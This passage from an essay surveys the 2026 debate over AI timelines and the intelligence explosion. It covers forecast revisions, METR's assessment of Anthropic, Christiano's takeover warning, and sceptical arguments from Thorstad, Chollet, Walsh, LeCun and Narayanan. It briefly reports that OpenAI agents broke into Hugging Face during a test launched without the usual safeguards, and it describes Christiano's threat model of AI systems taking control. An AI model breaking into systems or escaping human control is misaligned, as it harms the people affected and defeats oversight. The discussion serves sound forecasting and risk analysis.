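Over the following months, the forecast dates moved back. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model had, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By January 2026, the press was reporting forecasts of autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

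Critics took the delay as an admission. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. He complained that the United States had built its policy around a fantasy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was also annoyed.

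The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI is an automated coder if a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. They estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the speed depicted in AI 2027.

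Their favourite method in August was based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would bring uplift to 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

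The date depends heavily on the inputs. A doubling time of three and a half months brings it forward to November 2027. If uplift starts at 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study it thought underestimated uplift, the date is delayed to 2029. Anthropic's employees estimate their uplift at 4.

### From METR's estimate to a forecast of 2027

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that, in its judgement, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by up to three years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's report as the biggest single influence on the change.

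They first calculated that progress would be 1.7 times as fast as the historical pace if AI were the only cause of the acceleration. One can roughly reproduce this figure from METR's numbers. Benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, an excess of 0.9. If AI causes 80% of that excess, it adds 0.72, for an AI-driven pace of about 1.7.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI-driven acceleration reaches this level five months later, so the authors concluded that the real world was five months ahead of the scenario, after trailing it in August. They also stress that progress at 1.7 times the pace is a much bigger change than staff becoming 1.7 times as productive. Progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so more productive staff alone would speed it up by less.

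The next step is to get from this pace to a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR). A company has one when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The authors tried several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
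| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's full model that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |

After weighing these results, all the authors forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Lifland's median had been around 2030. The authors are less sure about AI that can automate all white-collar work, and give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

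Most of the methods use data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if Anthropic is unusual, several rows of the table would be wrong for the same reason.

The February date is also weak because it comes from the few simulated futures that ran far ahead of the rest. Only three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model, the most aggressive, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a pace of 1.7 by November 2026. A model that assigned such a low probability to the present pace may also be wrong about what comes next. The authors looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

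METR's central estimate could also be too high. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven pace would be between about 1.2 and 2.6 times the old rate. The lower pace would have been much less surprising under the old model, so somebody who trusted that model should have leaned towards it. The authors wanted to publish quickly because of the urgency, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

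### Christiano's warning and a milder reading

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in the week the AI Futures Project published its update. In the first, reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought the chance would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and expected the risk in practice to be lower but still exceptionally high.

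Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as giving perhaps a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if development does not slow. Christiano put the risk of losing control in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed.

Paul Christiano used to be known for modest forecasts, but his views have changed a lot. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he told Patel there was a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. As late as September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). Christiano says his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress. AI's performance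 on research problems in mathematics and computer science had recently changed his mind, and so had reports from METR and Anthropic about Anthropic's pace.

Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at one in three, so he thinks it probably won't. He is alarmed by how bad the outcome could be and how little time there would be to prepare. He told the audience that no quantitative model or set of similar past events yields these numbers, so any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

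Other people have since repeated Christiano's dates. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had been telling audiences that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. After hearing Christiano say that it might happen within 18 months, he called the prospect terrifying and said he would pass the message on to government leaders. Hinton's endorsement shows that he takes Christiano seriously, but it shouldn't count as an independent estimate.

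Zvi accepts most of the argument and still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Small differences in how quickly an exponential trend accelerates can change the date by a lot, and past observations are noisy. He advises against plans that depend on having more time than this or that would fail if things take longer.

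Zvi was also puzzled that METR's report surprised anyone. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this sort of acceleration for months, so people who changed their predicted dates in November should have done so earlier. This criticism is fair for readers who had ignored the companies. But it was reasonable to wait for METR's inspection, because an outsider's inspection of a company's data is stronger evidence than the company's account of its own progress.

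### Public evidence, private evidence and extrapolation

Anyone can check the early part of the case, because the benchmark trends and many of the mathematical proofs are public. The acceleration is harder to check. Zvi concedes that the released models alone could also fit a different explanation, in which Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation.

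METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The figure of 1.7 also depends on the 80% share, which is METR's judgement about causes, not a measurement.

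Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that recent trends will continue or steepen, even in the part of research that AI now does worst. Nobody has observed an AI that can replace a company's best researchers, let alone one that has turned itself into a superintelligence. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google already contradict these forecasts, because AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

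The claim that institutions will react too late is also partly a forecast. Amodei's essay, the European summit and METR's access to Anthropic suggest that some institutions are reacting. Whether they are reacting fast enough depends on the dates in dispute.

### The hopeful, the alarmed and those who say it has begun

Kurzweil is among the hopeful, and looks forward to people merging with AI and becoming much smarter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started and that people would adapt to it step by step. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who co-hosts an AI podcast, expects recursive self-improvement within a year. He nevertheless put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" in a debate with Liron Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He reasons that no single system can take control of the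 future, because many AI systems will compete with one another and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

Kokotajlo, who expects the explosion in 2027, describes himself as "scared, sad, and angry". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares says in Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that if anybody builds an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. His reason is that companies grow AI systems by adjusting trillions of numbers automatically, and nobody can find and correct the part that makes a system misbehave. This claim is about what superintelligence would do whenever it comes, so someone could accept it while expecting superintelligence in 2080. Hinton is less certain of disaster, and in December 2024 he put the risk of human extinction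 from AI within thirty years at 10–20%.

A few of the most powerful people in the industry say an intelligence explosion has already begun. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and Altman said much the same on a podcast later in the year. Google co-founder Sergey Brin made a narrower claim on 14 October, saying Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", with its researchers and models working together on the next models.

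In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus objects that, as far as he knows, none of these company heads has defined "singularity". He argues that none of the usual definitions has been met. One is technology beyond human control, but people can still switch AI off, and the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face did so in a test that a person at OpenAI had launched without the ordinary safeguards. Nobody has merged with machines, which is Kurzweil's definition, or built Good's ultraintelligent machine. Marcus also lists ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems can do at most two.

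This is a good answer to Musk and Altman. If a speaker never says what would count as the singularity, no evidence could show that it hasn't arrived. But Marcus's tests all concern the present, so they do little to answer Kokotajlo or Christiano. Both agree that the explosion hasn't happened yet, and both have said in some detail what they expect. Marcus also disputes their dates, since he thinks superintelligence most likely won't come this decade, but he needs other arguments for that.

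The objection has less force against Brin. His remark fairly clearly means that Google's researchers now use AI to help build its successors. That is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, and it probably happens at every leading AI company. The AI Futures Project forecasts a much stronger form for 2027, in which models could do the work without the researchers.

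## The view that the singularity is unlikely or rests on bad arguments

People who doubt the singularity make two separate arguments. One is that self-improving machines would meet diminishing returns and other obstacles whatever technology they used, so their intelligence would not grow explosively. The other is that today's technology, the language model, is the wrong kind of system to reach human-level intelligence.

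A person can accept either argument and reject the other. The philosopher David Thorstad, who makes the most careful case about growth, grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not through language models.

### Thorstad on the burden of proof

Thorstad argues against a strong claim. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the view that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and human history breaks with its past.

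Exponential growth is often too slow to produce a singularity. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if the quantity doubles every two years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling times shrink and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. In one model from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

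Thorstad argues that a claim like the singularity hypothesis starts with a low probability, so its advocates need many strong reasons for it. Showing that nothing rules it out is not enough, and neither is extending a current trend, because fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Theodore Modis similarly argued that an S-shaped curve fits the data better than Kurzweil's exponential, and that the growth in complexity should have peaked around 1990.

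Whether accelerating growth is extraordinary depends on what it is compared with. A commenter on *Summary*, Nicholas Kruus's digest of the paper, cited research finding that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, which would make further acceleration the continuation of an old pattern. In a debate under another summary, by Riley Harris, Thorstad replied that economies have moved from slower to faster kinds of growth, but that the fastest sustained growth ever observed is exponential. Both arguments rely on the history of economies rather than of intelligence, so neither provides a reliable starting probability. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he asks why the growth should continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

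### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Hardware capacity kept doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law, only because companies put in much more labour and money. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold.

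The fact that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't by itself prevent an explosion. An eighteenfold rise in research effort over 43 years means that each doubling of computing power took about 14% more effort than the last. Suppose AI systems did all the research on chips, and each doubling let companies run twice as many of them. The next doubling would then take 14% more work but have twice the workforce, so it would take only 57% as long as the one before.

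Several critics made this point without giving numbers, and Thorstad accepted it. He replied that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, only one reason to demand a strong argument from people who expect a singularity. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds some evidence that returns to software research are high enough for runaway growth, though it describes the evidence as mixed. Formal models of those returns are the best way to pursue the question.

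The chip example also relies on the assumption that research needs only researchers, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies to that assumption. If a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be shortened, the process can never run more than ten times as fast. For example, if a 100-day project consists of 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for an experiment, an AI that does the 90 days' work in one day finishes the project in 11 days. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

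Critics reply that intelligent researchers find ways around bottlenecks. If data run short, they can look for algorithms that need less data or use computing power to generate more. This reply is good for software, where one input can often replace another, but weaker for factories.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out how timing affects a loop in which each generation of AI produces the next. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the gains add up to infinity while the times between generations add up to a finite total. If every generation takes at least a week, there is no such date, however large the gains. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity. Bottlenecks are therefore a very good argument against a singularity in the mathematical sense, but a much weaker one against a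 few years of startling progress.

Thorstad's point about physical limits has a similar scope. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they overheat if engineers pack them too closely, and new chip plants cost billions. Any way of improving AI will eventually run into limits like these. But they would rule out superintelligence only if they stopped AI near the human level, and nobody has shown that they would.

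### Whether intelligence keeps up with hardware

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad thinks few readers will believe. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially and performance grew roughly in a straight line. If intelligence follows that pattern, hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

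The result depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, and on the usual scale a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten every decade, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Chalmers conceded that his argument depends on choosing the right scale, and Thorstad's argument does too.

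Thorstad invited advocates to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential improvement, and wrote that no plausible one existed yet. METR's time horizons, which came out after the journal accepted his paper, are a reasonable candidate, but they only partly meet his challenge. They mostly cover software tasks. AI companies were also multiplying their computing power over the same years, so the trend doesn't show that capability grows as fast as its inputs.

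### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's argument depends on his proportionality thesis, which holds that skill at designing intelligent systems increases with intelligence. In support, he observed that Alan Turing's ability exceeded an average person's by a fairly small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

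Bostrom's argument starts from an equation:

rate of intelligence growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster, hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence (*I*). Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to *I* ÷ (1/*I*), or *I*².

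As historical evidence for the fall, he supposes that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, which would mean that each doubling was as easy as the last although twice as large. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, given the eighteenfold rise, and that doubling a machine's hardware does not double its intelligence.

Bostrom gives five other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds three plausible but modest: engineers could tidy up the first simulated brain, train systems on more data, or run them on better hardware. The other two are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that AI might improve itself quickly once it can reason well in general. Thorstad says these two restate the hope they are supposed to support.

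These criticisms succeed against both arguments as their authors published them. They don't show that nobody can make a better one.

### The reply that a smaller explosion is enough

Much of Thorstad's case depends on the word "sustained". In a comment on Kruus's *Summary*, a reader asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. Thorstad replied that a short burst would be like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader answered that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future, which might happen early in the process.

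In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought defend the singularity hypothesis by separating a strong version from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, easier to support and harder to attack. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities by enough to matter for safety.

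This is the best reply to Thorstad, because the warnings about AI in 2026 rarely depend on the version of the singularity he argues against. The AI takeover Christiano fears would require machines that people can't stop, and those could be far less than a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

The weak version also rests on a doubtful assumption, that a company can turn computing power into research staff. One critic of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson objected that different researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies can retrain and work on different problems, while a firm that hires more people has to settle for increasingly weak candidates. The critic answered that a software firm staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would be a "literal groupthink factory", since they would all share her blind spots. Both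 effects seem real, but nobody in the exchange had data on their size.

### Allen's complexity brake and Chollet's essay

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made an earlier case against runaway growth in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They thought that human-level AI would require a deep understanding of human cognition, and that the brake would slow progress towards that understanding.

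Kurzweil replied the same year that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks, because the genome specifies its design. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. But a short specification can still take a very long time to understand.

Neither of them described what happened. Engineers built language models by training large networks on text, without a theory of how the mind works, so the brake on understanding the brain slowed AI much less than Allen and Greaves expected. A similar brake could still slow AI research itself, but that is the same argument as Thorstad's fishing pond.

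François Chollet, an AI researcher who later designed the ARC-AGI tests, published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. He argued that intelligence is always suited to particular problems and surroundings, so it makes little sense to imagine increasing a machine's intelligence without limit. He also argued that no individual brain has designed something more intelligent than itself, and that such design comes from civilisation, as billions of people build on one another's work. Science already produces better tools for doing science, yet Chollet thought it advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists grew exponentially.

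Chollet relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems are noise. He argued that the real world has regularities a general learner can exploit, which is how brains that evolved on the savannah came to plan trips to the Moon.

Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing in that exchange. Chollet has a stronger point about civilisation, but it no longer clearly supports the sceptics, because the thousands of agents that Anthropic runs at once resemble a small society of researchers more than one brain trying to improve itself.

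By 2025 Chollet had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, and had co-founded a company, Ndea, to work on it. The shorter estimate is compatible with the essay, which is about what happens after machines reach human level.

### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gives six arguments against runaway growth but still predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies to each argument in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He had made many of Walsh's arguments himself in 2015, but he leans towards thinking the singularity will happen.

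One argument against the singularity is that speed is not intelligence, so a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that an old processor too slow for live speech recognition can do it once it is sped up. He admits the dog example is speculation, but he has a point about software, since current models often solve harder problems when they have longer to work on them.

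*Human intelligence is not a special threshold.* Walsh sees no reason why growth should take off at the human level. Yampolskiy's reply is about the theory of computation. A simpler reply is that people do AI research, so something changes when machines can do it as well as people can, even if nothing else about the human level is special.

*Doing a task is different from getting better at learning.* Walsh rates this among his strongest arguments, and Yampolskiy calls it probably the strongest of the six. In 2016 Walsh could fairly write that deep learning had got much better at recognising speech without getting any better at improving deep learning. People had made all the improvements. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint from December 2025, claims more broadly that experiments in self-improvement always produce modest gains for a cycle or two and then level off.

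Evidence from 2026 has weakened this argument considerably. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, then its skill at programming and research has carried over into making better AI. But people still direct the work, and nobody has seen the gains compound over many generations of AI.

*Diminishing returns.* Walsh points out that if each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve itself forever without more than doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose terms shrink while the total grows without limit. His mathematics is right, but the series grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. By Ord's theorem, it could still produce a singularity if each generation took half as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the twentieth would take about a minute, and the total would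 still be only 3.6. Yampolskiy's reply therefore shows that shrinking gains need not have a ceiling, but it doesn't make an explosion any more likely.

The last two arguments concern *physical limits* and *computational complexity*. Walsh notes that no machine can solve undecidable problems, and that even exponentially faster computers fail on some problems whose difficulty grows faster than their speed. Naam makes the same point in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, adding that being twice as smart as a human doesn't let anybody become infinitely smart. George Dvorsky replies there that nobody claims it does, only that AI might go from very low to very high intelligence in a short time. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligence need not solve unsolvable problems, because many hard problems are solvable. Both replies are sound, since people can't solve those problems either and have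 still transformed the planet.

In a later book, extracted on Scroll.in, Walsh repeats that the singularity might never happen. The extract opens with the fast-thinking dog again, and in it he promises new arguments.

### Whether language models are the wrong path

LeCun still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has argued for years that text contains too little of what people know about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about two million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total, which is about as much as all the text that trains a large model. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in the world and plan with those predictions.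 He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which pursues this approach.

LeCun has also argued that errors build up as a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of staying on course, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. This assumes that the model can never notice and correct a mistake, but current systems do so by running their code, reading the error messages and trying again. METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, which would be close to impossible if his calculation described how these systems work.

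Marcus has long objected that neural networks do well on examples like their training data but fail unpredictably on others. He therefore favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He also thinks that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI has made great progress on some but little on others. He doubts that people will ever look back on a single moment as the singularity.

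*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more mathematically that a model drifts towards a degenerate state if it trains repeatedly on its own output with nothing from outside to correct it. But the paper exempts systems that receive outside correction, which AI companies have wherever a computer can check the result, as with tests for code and formal proofs in mathematics. The argument is stronger in fields where only people can judge the work.

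### What the ARC-AGI and FrontierMath results change

ARC-AGI-1, a test that Chollet designed to resist memorisation, used to be good evidence for the sceptics' view. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People found most of the puzzles easy, but language models did very badly. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

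ARC-AGI-3 is harder. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in September.

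The same happened in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original problems, and its top tier, Tier 4, is at research level. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many faulty problems and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43, but those changes can't explain a rise of that size.

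These results refute some confident claims that systems built on language models can't work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, can't do research-level mathematics, or had stopped improving. They also make Marcus's count of two or fewer out of ten tests look a little dated, since he made it before GPT-6 Astra came out. One of the tests, which he borrowed from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, is learning a new video game within hours. The ARC-AGI-3 games are far simpler than commercial ones, so Astra may still fail that test, but it's no longer obvious that it would.

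Marcus can fairly reply that today's leading systems are more than language models, since they write and run programs, search, and use proof checkers, much as he recommended. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing its memory of the game, so much of the performance depends on what surrounds the model. If "language model" means a bare text predictor, Marcus and LeCun may well be right that it would never have got this far. But that is little help in predicting when a singularity might happen, because companies can add whatever parts they need.

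Neither test covers the physical world, where LeCun's argument is strongest, or the months of learning on the job that a new employee does. A system can also score well on puzzles and proofs and still produce the invented facts and odd lapses that Marcus complains about. The ARC Prize Foundation itself does not claim that Astra is AGI.

These results do little to weaken the arguments about growth, because a test score measures what one system can do, not how much harder the next improvement will be. But those arguments don't count against superhuman machines. Walsh expected such machines around the middle of the century and denied only that their intelligence would then grow explosively. He could still be right about that even if they arrive in 2030, decades earlier than he expected.

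## The view that AI will change much, but gradually

Many people accept that AI is improving fast but doubt that the world will change at the same speed. Some point to how much work it takes to turn a new model into something a hospital or law firm can rely on. Others think AI still lacks abilities that will take years to develop. A few expect superhuman machines fairly soon but think an intelligence explosion would make less difference than people suppose.

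### AI as normal technology

The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. Normal technologies can still be very disruptive, and the journalist Derek Thompson notes that on this account it is normal for a technology to produce bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a chaotic period before safety rules catch up.

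The argument separates four steps that people often treat as one. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the slower change in working habits, organisations and laws that makes the product useful on a large scale. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from programming. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who build simple apps with it are the early adopters. With diffusion, people might each have software tailored to them. Each step has its own limits on its speed, so faster invention does not necessarily speed up the others.

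In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) explained why even software engineers still have plenty to do. They decide what to build, write the code, and deliver it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and everything else took as long as before, a team would finish only 1.5 times as fast. This calculation depends on AI being unable to do the other two thirds, which people who expect an explosion dispute.

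He also distinguishes capability from reliability. An AI agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might always succeed at the same 70% of the tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any of them. A company can automate work with the first agent, but it has to check everything the second one does. Narayanan's team examined models from three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

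In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their view, which is why they called it strange that interest in their essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025.

They also hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that governments should concentrate on making society resilient. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that this objection does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. The claim that risks arise at deployment is the weakest part of the framework, because the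 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage during a test, when no customer had adopted them.

### Doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit how well people do most tasks. Modern people would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past, although human brains are much the same. They see AI as one more tool, so better AI also makes people more capable, and the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI.

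Some tasks also have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Narayanan gives the example of predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, which chaos theory rules out. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit on them.

Comparing AI alone with people who use AI is helpful only as long as the people improve the result. In chess, a person who overrules a modern program usually makes the move worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess but think few real-world tasks resemble it. Even if they are right, that does not show that the concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

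The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that a later version will eventually exceed human intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison is meaningless, but it doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments, since the need for them could slow down even a very intelligent machine.

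In his keynote, Narayanan distinguished four things that many people expect to arrive together: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any of the others. For instance, a laboratory that automated its own research would not cure cancer just by doing so, because the hard part of developing a medical treatment is often the clinical trials, which can need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

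Recursive self-improvement could mean different things. At one extreme, an AI system proposes many small changes to its design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. Researchers have been able to do this in some form for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who contribute to the field. Narayanan expects the near-term kind to improve things a computer can measure, such as speed and efficiency. He doubts it will do much for creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly, though he presents his ideas about AI creativity as hypotheses.

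### What would count against the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that most of the remaining error in forecasts comes from real unpredictability, so teams of experts with simple software can already do nearly as well as anyone could.

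The persuasion prediction is harder to test than it sounds. Suppose an AI system persuades far more people to give to charity than a professional fundraiser does. The system is clearly more persuasive, but the donors may not have acted against their interests, so both sides could say the result supports them.

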